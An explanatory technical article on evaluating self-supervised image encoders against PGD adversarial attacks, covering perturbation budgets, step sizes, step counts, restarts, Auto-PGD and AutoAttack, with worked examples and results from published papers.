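# Self-supervised image encoders under few-step PGD attacks: the effect of perturbation budget, step size and number of steps

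## What is a self-supervised image encoder, and how is one attacked?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, which a simpler program can use to work out what the picture shows. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this from unlabelled images. Researchers often compare such encoders by how well they withstand adversarial attacks, which are very small changes to the pixels, deliberately chosen to cause a wrong prediction. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses how much a pixel's value may change in total, how much it changes in one step and how many steps to take, and the resulting accuracy depends on all three.

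### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining trains an image encoder on images alone, without the label for each image that supervised training needs. The training signal comes from a pretext task, which *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes as a task that needs only unlabelled inputs. Most methods make two "views" of one image, such as two random crops with the colours shifted, and train the encoder to give both views similar features. The encoder could achieve this trivially by outputting the same vector for every image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) calls this failure representation collapse, and the main families of methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

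Contrastive methods add negatives, which are views of other images, and training pushes their features away from those of the current image. SimCLR uses the rest of the batch as negatives, so Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 images in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which gave each pair 16,382 negatives. MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), instead keeps a queue of features from earlier batches, computed by a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

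Self-distillation trains an encoder without negatives. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output on another view of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, which gives the student an extra predictor network to avoid collapse. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, which centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs, also to avoid collapse. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues added a second task, matching the teacher's output on masked patches of the image, and trained on 142 million curated images.

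Decorrelation methods use statistics computed over a whole batch. *On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins* (2025) describes Barlow Twins as correlating every feature of one view with every feature of the other and pushing the resulting matrix towards the identity. The aim is for each feature to agree with itself across views and be uncorrelated with the rest. *VICReg* (2021) applies separate penalties for distance between the two views, features that vary too little across the batch, and features that vary together.

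*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) presents SwAV, a clustering method that assigns each view a code based on a set of learned prototypes. The network learns to predict the code of one view from the features of another.

Masked reconstruction trains an encoder without pairs of views. In the masked autoencoder (MAE) from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the encoder processes a random quarter of an image's patches and a small decoder fills in the missing pixels. The decoder is used only during pretraining.

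The boundaries between these families are partly a matter of convention. Balestriero and colleagues group SwAV with Barlow Twins and VICReg and discuss MoCo under two headings. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy put clustering methods in a separate group in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. A claim that one family resists attack better than another therefore depends a little on how the methods are grouped.

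### From features to accuracy

A feature vector is neither right nor wrong. To measure accuracy, someone has to add a head, a classifier that turns the features into one score per class, and train it with labels. The highest score is the prediction. (SimCLR and its relatives also have a "projection head", a small network between the encoder and the pretraining loss. Chen and colleagues throw it away after pretraining, and it is not the head in this sense.)

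There are two standard ways to train the head. In a linear probe, the encoder stays frozen and the head is a single linear layer, so the result depends on how useful the pretrained features already are for the task. In fine-tuning, the encoder and head train together on the labelled task, starting from the pretrained weights. This changes the encoder's weights, so the fine-tuned encoder is, strictly, a different encoder from the pretrained one.

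The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning affects measured accuracy even without an attack. Scardecchia collects results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, for one mid-sized vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. With a linear probe, MAE reaches 68.0% and DINO 78.2%, but after fine-tuning both reach 83.6%. He et al. found a similar pattern within MAE. Deepening the decoder, which is discarded after pretraining, from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Caron et al. report that both protocols are also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. An attack on the class prediction acts on the encoder and head together, so accuracy under attack reflects the robustness of both combined.

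### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting pixel values about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record.

They argue that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the output increases the output by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

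To compare attacks fairly, researchers fix a budget ε. If x is the original image and δ the change to it, the rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. (A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the budget applies to each.) Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows each one to move by a single level, and 8/255 allows eight. The budget does not limit how many pixels move, and usually nearly all of them do. It is a stand-in for "a person would not notice", and a rough one: Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopt it as a natural choice and leave better notions of visual similarity to later work.

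These attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the weights of both encoder and head and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. Attackers without these weights can, for instance, build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attack and more than 64% against attacks without white-box access.

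The attacker also needs a number to push on. Whether a prediction is right or wrong is no help, since it stays constant until it suddenly flips. The cross-entropy loss varies smoothly. If the model gives the true class y a probability p, the loss is

L = −log p

which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training lowers this loss by changing the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the pixels.

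### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one move:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x_adv the attacked image, y the true label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero, which keeps the direction and discards the size.

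The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Close to x the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so changing value i by δᵢ raises the loss by about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the matching entry of the gradient. Each δᵢ can be at most ε in size, so the loss rises most when every value changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, however small gᵢ is. The total increase is about ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this is exactly the most damaging change within the budget for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. It is only an approximation for a deep network, whose gradient changes as the image does.

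PGD takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its nearest edge. (Their printed formula has the gradient at x, but the iteration needs it at the current image xₜ.) The attack repeats this K times. It can begin at x itself or, as in their experiments, at a random point within the budget. With K = 1, α = ε and a start at x, PGD is just FGSM.

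In an attack that starts from the original image with a step size of 3/255, a budget of 4/255 allows a pixel value of 120 to end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

If the gradient for this pixel is positive in the first step, the pixel's value rises by 3, from 120 to 123. This is within the budget, so the projection doesn't change it.

The second step uses a new gradient, computed at the altered image, where nearly every other pixel has also changed. If the sign is still positive, the value goes to 126 and the projection brings it back to 124. If the sign has flipped, the value returns to 120. FGSM with the same budget would have moved the pixel straight to 124 in its only step, without a second gradient to correct the direction. The result must also be a valid image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), so a pixel that starts at 253 stops at 255 even though its budget would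 allow 257.

### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change δ within the budget. Nobody can find this worst case for a large network by trying every δ. Even at ε = 1/255, with whole pixel levels only, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image has up to three options, which gives about 10^71,820 candidate images.

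An attack tries a handful of those candidates. If one of them fools the model, a harmful change exists for that image. If none does, a harmful change may still exist among the candidates the attack didn't try. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others, so the measured accuracy is equal to or higher than robust accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and 30 of them are still classified correctly after PGD. If PGD missed harmful changes within the budget for 12 of those 30, robust accuracy is 18%, not the measured 30%. Missed changes can only make the measured accuracy too high, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the attack stays within the budget. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound, because it is the accuracy under an attack that changes nothing.

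How loose the bound is depends on the attack and the network. There is some evidence that PGD's bound is fairly tight. Mądry and colleagues took five examples each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each one. The restarts ended at many different images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they grant that isolated images with much higher loss may exist. Those runs continued until the loss stopped rising, so they don't provide the same assurance for an attack limited to a few steps.

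### Why the settings became a question

People reuse these encoders widely, mostly in their original form, pretrained without adversarial examples. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a single frozen encoder as a base for many tasks, and lists histopathology, medical imaging and remote sensing among the fields that could benefit. A weakness in an encoder shared by many systems could affect all of them, so it is useful to know which pretraining method gives the most robust features.

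Balestriero and colleagues mention evidence that self-supervised models can be more robust to adversarial examples than supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one on ImageNet and concluded in favour of self-supervision, although three of the seven scored below the supervised network in the paper's average over several attacks. They also observe that most robustness studies of contrastive learning use small datasets and rely mainly on FGSM and PGD.

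Evaluations often use only one or two attack settings. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) attacked linear probes on DINO and DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracies between 94% and 98% fell to 0.00 for every standard encoder. These encoders are clearly not robust to this attack at 8/255, but the identical scores don't rank them or show how they would compare at 1/255.

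Attack settings that leave some accuracy have a different problem, which is that the results may not rank encoders correctly. If encoder A keeps 30% accuracy under an attack and encoder B keeps 25%, their robust accuracies are at most 30% and 25% respectively, so B could still be the more robust of the two. Ranking them also requires a reason to think that the attack came about equally close to the worst case on both.

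## What do the budget, the step size and the number of steps each control?

The budget determines which altered images count as attacks, and therefore the robust accuracy that an evaluation is meant to estimate. A budget of 2/255 allows every image that 1/255 allows and many more, so raising the budget can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. The step size and the number of steps affect only how well PGD searches among the allowed images, so changing them affects only the measured accuracy.

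### The units of the budget

Papers write the perturbation budget on different scales. Mądry and colleagues use 8 for CIFAR-10, on a 0–255 pixel scale, and 0.3 for MNIST, on a 0–1 scale. The MNIST budget equals 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. Other papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255.

Preprocessing also changes the scale of ε. Most ImageNet pipelines divide pixel values by 255, then subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation σ, which is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. A change of ε before this normalisation becomes ε/σ after it, so 1/255 grows from 0.0039 to about 0.017. If an evaluator forgets the conversion and allows a change of 0.0039 in the normalised values, the attack can change each original pixel value by less than a quarter of a grey level. The same mistake reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 1.8/255.

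The simplest safeguard is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network and attack the pixels before they are normalised. The limits for a valid image must also match the input scale. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, takes the smallest and largest allowed input values as optional settings, so the user has to supply them.

A budget of 0.25/255 lets the attack change each pixel value by at most a quarter of a grey level, which an 8-bit image file can't store. If the clean image has whole-number levels, rounding to the nearest level on saving restores it exactly and removes the perturbation. Software that cuts off the fraction instead can turn a clean value of 120, perturbed to 119.75, into 119, a change four times the budget. Accuracy at 0.25/255 therefore measures how a network responds to inputs that can't be saved as ordinary 8-bit image files. It can still be useful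 for comparing encoders whose accuracy all falls to zero at larger budgets.

The ℓ∞ budget doesn't show how large the whole change is. For that, researchers often use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all d values in an image move by the full ε, the ℓ2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = ε√d

If every value in an image can change by at most ε, the ℓ2 change is at most ε√d, where d is the number of values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so on the 0 to 1 scale its largest possible ℓ2 change is about 1.52 at a budget of 1/255 and 0.38 at 0.25/255. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, and its largest possible ℓ2 change at 8/255 is about 1.74. In ℓ2 terms, a budget of 1/255 on an ImageNet-sized image therefore allows almost as large a change as 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

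Whether the attack is applied before or after the image is enlarged matters for the same reason. Encoders pretrained at 224 by 224 pixels are often given enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and an attack on the enlarged image can change 49 times as many values as an attack on the 32 by 32 original.

These budgets are not equivalent. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.52, an attacker could change two pixel values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 limits the change in each value to 1.

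### Steps that are too small

Suppose PGD starts from the clean image. Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, and clipping can only bring it back towards its original value. After K steps, the value has therefore moved by at most

min(ε, Kα)

If Kα is less than ε, no pixel reaches the edge of the budget. Five steps of 0.1/255 move each pixel at most 0.5/255 from its clean value, so if ε is 1/255, the evaluation measures robustness at half the stated budget.

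When Kα equals ε, a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With ten steps of ε/10, one step in the other direction leaves the pixel at 0.8ε.

### Steps that are too large

Attacks with a budget of 8/255 often use a step size of 2/255, a quarter of the budget. Mądry and colleagues used this step size on CIFAR-10, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used it on DINO and DINOv2. If an evaluator lowers the budget to 1/255 and keeps the same step size, each step is twice the budget.

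Let δ be the current change to one pixel value, somewhere between −ε and ε, and let α be at least 2ε. If the gradient is positive, the step takes the change to

δ + α ≥ −ε + 2ε = ε

and clipping sets it to exactly ε. If the gradient is negative, the same argument gives −ε. Only a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is. Leaving aside those pixels and the limits at 0 and 255, one step of PGD becomes

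xₜ₊₁ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))

When the step size is at least twice the budget, each PGD step follows the FGSM formula with the gradient taken at the current image. The allowed images form a box with one dimension for each pixel value, and every step lands on a corner of that box. Making the step even larger has no effect. At a budget of 1/255, for example, steps of 2/255 and 200/255 produce identical images.

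Jumping between corners of the box does no harm if the loss is close to linear across the box, because the most damaging image is then at a corner, but it fails if the loss peaks inside. For example, if the loss for a single pixel is highest at δ = 0.25ε, the gradient at ε is negative, so PGD jumps to −ε, where the gradient is positive, and then jumps back without ever getting near the peak. Steps of ε/10 from the clean image would soon alternate between 0.2ε and 0.3ε, on either side of the peak.

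Smaller fixed steps can also end in a loop. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), this often happens on images that resist the attack, because clipping keeps pushing the perturbed image back into the box. Each new image depends only on the one before it, so once an image recurs, the rest of the run repeats what PGD has already tried. For such images, raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 may change nothing. Stopping when an image recurs doesn't change whether the attack succeeds, and it cut PGD computation by up to 96%, depending on the network.

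### Choosing the step size

The table compares four step sizes for attacks that start from the clean image with a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives the total distance Kα, then the furthest a pixel can end up from its original value, both in grey levels.

| Step size α | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 (0.1/255) | 0.5, reaches 0.5 | 1, reaches 1 | 2, reaches 1 |
| ε/4 (0.25/255) | 1.25, reaches 1 | 2.5, reaches 1 | 5, reaches 1 |
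| 2.5ε/K (0.5/255, 0.25/255 and 0.125/255) | 2.5, reaches 1 | 2.5, reaches 1 | 2.5, reaches 1 |
| 2/255 (2ε) | 10, corners only | 20, corners only | 40, corners only |

The rule α = 2.5ε/K comes from a later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues, who attacked their networks at many budgets with 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. They chose this size so that PGD could reach the edge of the budget from any starting point and still move along it. A pixel needs 80% of the steps to move the longest distance, from −ε to ε, and 40% to reach the edge from its clean value. With K = 5, that second move takes two steps and leaves three for corrections.

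Under this rule, 20 steps cover the same total distance as five, because each step is a quarter as long. With a fixed step size, 20 steps cover four times the distance. Raising K from 5 to 20 is therefore a different experiment in each case, and the two can lead to different conclusions about whether more steps help.

### Random starts and restarts

With a random start, the attack's first step doesn't rely on the gradient at the clean image, which may point in a poor direction. CleverHans, for instance, can draw the starting point uniformly from the full range the budget allows.

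With a random start, many pixels also begin on the wrong side of zero and use some of their steps to cross back. Five steps of ε/4 can move a pixel at most 1.25ε, so one that starts below −0.25ε can't reach ε. On average, this affects 37.5% of the pixels that should end at ε, compared with 75% for five steps of ε/10.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM, a one-step attack, with a version that first makes a small random change to the image. The random change made the attack stronger on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, where accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weaker on the same architecture trained against PGD, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%.

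Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points, because runs from the same point would be identical, and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start, 91.8% after 100 steps from one start, 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) uses a toy example to show why restarts help. The input is a single number, and there are three classes. Only one wrong class can score highest within the budget, and it does so at the left edge of the allowed range. An attack that starts in the right half follows the gradient to the right edge, where the other wrong class comes close to the highest score but never reaches it. One random start finds the error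 half the time, and two find it 75% of the time.

Their MultiTargeted attack targets a particular wrong class in each restart, and in the toy example it succeeds every time with two restarts. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 44.05%. Ordinary PGD reached 44.51% with the same number of gradient computations, spread over 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. When computation is limited, Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the step size and the loss with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

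### Keeping the best image or the last

The loss doesn't have to rise at every step. PGD may find a misclassified image at step 3 and move to a correctly classified one by step 5. An evaluator who checks only the last image counts this as a failed attack. The general PGD procedure in Gowal and colleagues' paper compares every image with the best one so far, across all steps and restarts, and can stop as soon as the network misclassifies one.

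The effect of the number of steps, K, depends on whether the evaluator counts a success at any step or only at the last one. If the step size and starting point are fixed, the first five steps of a 20-step attack are identical to a five-step attack. When every success counts, accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level as K grows. When only the last image counts, accuracy can rise. In the extreme case, PGD alternates between two corners, only one of which fools the network, and the outcome depends on whether K is odd or even. If the step size is instead set to 2.5ε/K, each value of K produces a different path, so accuracy can rise with K even if every success counts.

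"Best" should mean any image that fools the network, which isn't always the one with the highest cross-entropy loss. If the true class has probability 0.40 and a wrong class has 0.45, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.30 and seven others have 0.10 each, the prediction is right, although the loss is higher, at 1.20.

### Experiments with fixed and shrinking steps

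Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested fixed step sizes on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They ran 1,000 steps at each of seven sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and tracked the highest loss and lowest accuracy so far on 1,000 test images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which didn't produce better attacks in the end. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

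They also compared three step sizes on 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with 100 steps and five restarts each. The table shows the accuracy (%) of four of the CIFAR-10 models under plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, 8/255 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, 8/255 | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 |
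| Adversarial training by "feature scattering", 8/255 | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 |
| Ensemble of networks trained to be diverse, 0.02 | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 |

The choice of step size hardly matters for the first two networks, against which corner-jumping with steps of 2ε is one or two points worse. It is much worse against the ensemble but about ten points better against the feature-scattering network. The feature-scattering network appears more robust than the one trained on extra images when the steps are ε/10, but less robust when they are 2ε.

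Croce and Hein suspect that gradients are a poor guide on the loss surface of networks like this one, and that steps of 2ε therefore work as an "informed random search". No single step size was best for every network, but ε/4 with momentum (which carries over part of the previous move) was most often the strongest.

One remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with a step of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale and divide it by ten halfway through the attack and again after three quarters. At a budget of 8/255, the steps go from about 3.2ε to 0.32ε and then 0.03ε. They combine this schedule with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel using its past gradients. They report that the usual method, which follows gradient signs with a fixed step near ε/10, was suboptimal on every dataset and network they tested over a year.

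Tuning the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network from 89.62% to 89.03% with 100 steps and 50 restarts. On a CIFAR-10 network, with 20 steps and ten restarts, it made almost no difference (45.21% before and 45.18% after). Gowal and colleagues tuned the optimiser and the loss along with the step size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of shrinking the steps.

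Both papers studied networks trained to resist attack, so the percentages may be quite different for standard self-supervised encoders. The limits on how much a pixel's value can change are the same for any network.

### Auto-PGD

Gowal and colleagues' schedule shrinks the steps at fixed times. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper as these experiments, shrinks them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

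1. Set the step size to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. At each later step, work out where an ordinary PGD step would lead and call that image z. Then move three quarters of the way to z, add a quarter of the previous move, and clip: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).
3. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. In a 100-step attack, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
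5. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss hasn't improved since.
6. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss.

The large early steps explore the box, and the smaller ones refine the best image found so far. The second test in step 5 is meant to break loops. The momentum term in step 2 also keeps Auto-PGD from simply jumping between corners while the step size is 2ε. The checkpoint positions scale with the length of the attack, so a 20-step run has its first checkpoint after five steps.

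On the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than all six PGD variants (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of the 43 networks. It left 54.00% accuracy on average, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. The gain over a well-chosen fixed step size is modest, but with Auto-PGD an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which step size suits the network.

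Auto-PGD still clips the image back into the box after every step. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack that lets the image leave the box during the search but adds a penalty to the loss when it does. The attack found on average 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD at the same budget.

### AutoAttack

Even with a good step size, an attack can fail if its loss gives poor directions. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left the feature-scattering network with 62.03% accuracy. Croce and Hein therefore designed a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong-class score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class.

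AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on both losses with two other attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and no restarts.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- A targeted form of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes it as having no step size to tune.
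- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and looks only at the class scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. Running them takes up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries per image, compared with 5 to 20 steps for few-step PGD.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without adjusting it to any of them. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy from the reported 60.6% to 36.64%, and targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced it to 37.29%. Targeted Auto-PGD was always less than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, whereas Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

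### Combining losses at lower cost

Targeted attacks are slow because they repeat the search for every wrong class. An alternative is to use more than one loss in a single run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered measured accuracy by 1.39 points on average compared with using one loss. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, lowered accuracy by 1.05 points.

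*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) applied the idea to Auto-PGD. Their hybrid uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. A refined version adds a few steps in between that push the image away from the tenth most likely class. They tested it with 100 steps on adversarially trained networks.

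On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy and a budget of 8/255, untargeted Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 70.28% with the cross-entropy loss and 68.23% with the DLR loss. The simple hybrid of the two losses lowered it to 67.67%. The refined hybrid reached 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted Auto-PGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 69.55%, so the order matters.

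The refined hybrid came within 0.7 points of targeted Auto-PGD on all 12 networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested. In the ℓ∞ tests with a single start, it was five to seven times faster.

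## Why can one-step and many-step attacks give different answers?

A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, while a many-step attack recomputes the gradient after each step. If the gradient hardly changes within the budget, both attacks end at about the same image. If it changes a lot, the one-step attack can miss images that cause errors and that the many-step attack finds, so it overestimates accuracy under attack.

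### When one step is enough

FGSM treats the loss as linear around the clean image x. If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget ε, FGSM's single step would raise it by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient at x and ‖g‖₁ is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is the largest increase possible within the budget, so extra steps would add nothing.

A curved loss has a further term, which depends on its second derivatives Hᵢⱼ. FGSM changes each pixel value by εsᵢ, where sᵢ is the sign of gᵢ, so the loss changes by about

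ε‖g‖₁ + (ε²/2) Σ Hᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The first part grows with ε and the second with ε². Going from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplies the first by 8 and the second by 64, so a one-step attack that is nearly perfect at the small budget may be poor at the large one. The terms with two different pixels, i and j, matter because changing one pixel value can reverse the best direction for another. FGSM cannot account for these reversals because it chooses every direction before changing any pixel.

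Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the linear formula is exact only for infinitely small changes and that higher-order terms could dominate at a real budget. But in their experiments, the linear term dominated.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far a loss is from linear. Their quantity γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

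γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − Σ gᵢδᵢ|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This also means that FGSM reaches a loss within 2γ of the highest possible for this budget. No image within the budget has a loss above L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and FGSM's image has a loss of at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and changing it by δ changes the loss by

L(δ) = δ − δ²/0.6

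The units are arbitrary, and the clean image is at δ = 0, where the loss L is 0. The gradient, 1 − δ/0.3, is positive below δ = 0.3 and negative above it, so the loss peaks there at 0.15. It drops below the clean loss once δ passes 0.6.

FGSM finds a positive gradient at the clean image and moves to δ = ε, whatever the budget.

| Budget ε | Increase predicted by the linear formula | Change in loss under FGSM | Best possible increase |
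|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.667 | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.25, FGSM reaches the highest-loss point within the budget, although the linear formula overestimates the increase in loss. At ε = 1, FGSM moves far past the peak and produces an image with a lower loss than the clean one. The error of the linear formula is ε²/0.6, which is 0.017 at the smallest budget and 1.667 at the largest.

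PGD with a step size of 0.25 does much better at ε = 1. Its first step goes to δ = 0.25, where the gradient is still positive (0.167), so the second step goes to 0.5. There the gradient is −0.667, so the third step returns to 0.25, and the attack then alternates between these two points. It never reaches the peak, but its best image raises the loss by 0.146, which is 97% of the possible 0.15.

With a step size of 2, twice the budget, PGD jumps between the ends of the range. Its first step is the same as FGSM's, to δ = 1. The gradient there is −2.33, so the next step goes to δ = −1, where the loss is 2.667 below the clean loss. The gradient there is positive, so the attack returns to δ = 1 and repeats the cycle. Even after a thousand steps, it would not have found an image with a higher loss than the clean one.

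Suppose the prediction becomes wrong once the loss has risen by 0.1. FGSM then succeeds at a budget of 0.25 but fails at 0.5 and 1. The network is still vulnerable at the larger budgets, because they also allow the image that fooled it at 0.25. A one-step attack can therefore become weaker as its budget grows, and an evaluator who relied on FGSM would wrongly conclude that the network resists large changes but not small ones.

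### The same effect on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran one-step and many-step versions of the same attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with standard training. Both versions push the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The many-step version used steps of 1/255 and took more of them at larger budgets, up to 20 at 16/255. Clean accuracy was about 78%, and the table gives accuracy under attack (%).

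| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Many steps | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy rises by 2.3 points between 8/255 and 16/255, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with 50,000 test images. At 16/255, the network seems to withstand nearly 30% of attacks when tested with one step, but the many-step attack shows that it has almost no robustness. The accuracy gap between the two attacks is 7.5 points at the smallest budget and almost 29 at the largest, as one would expect if curvature were the cause.

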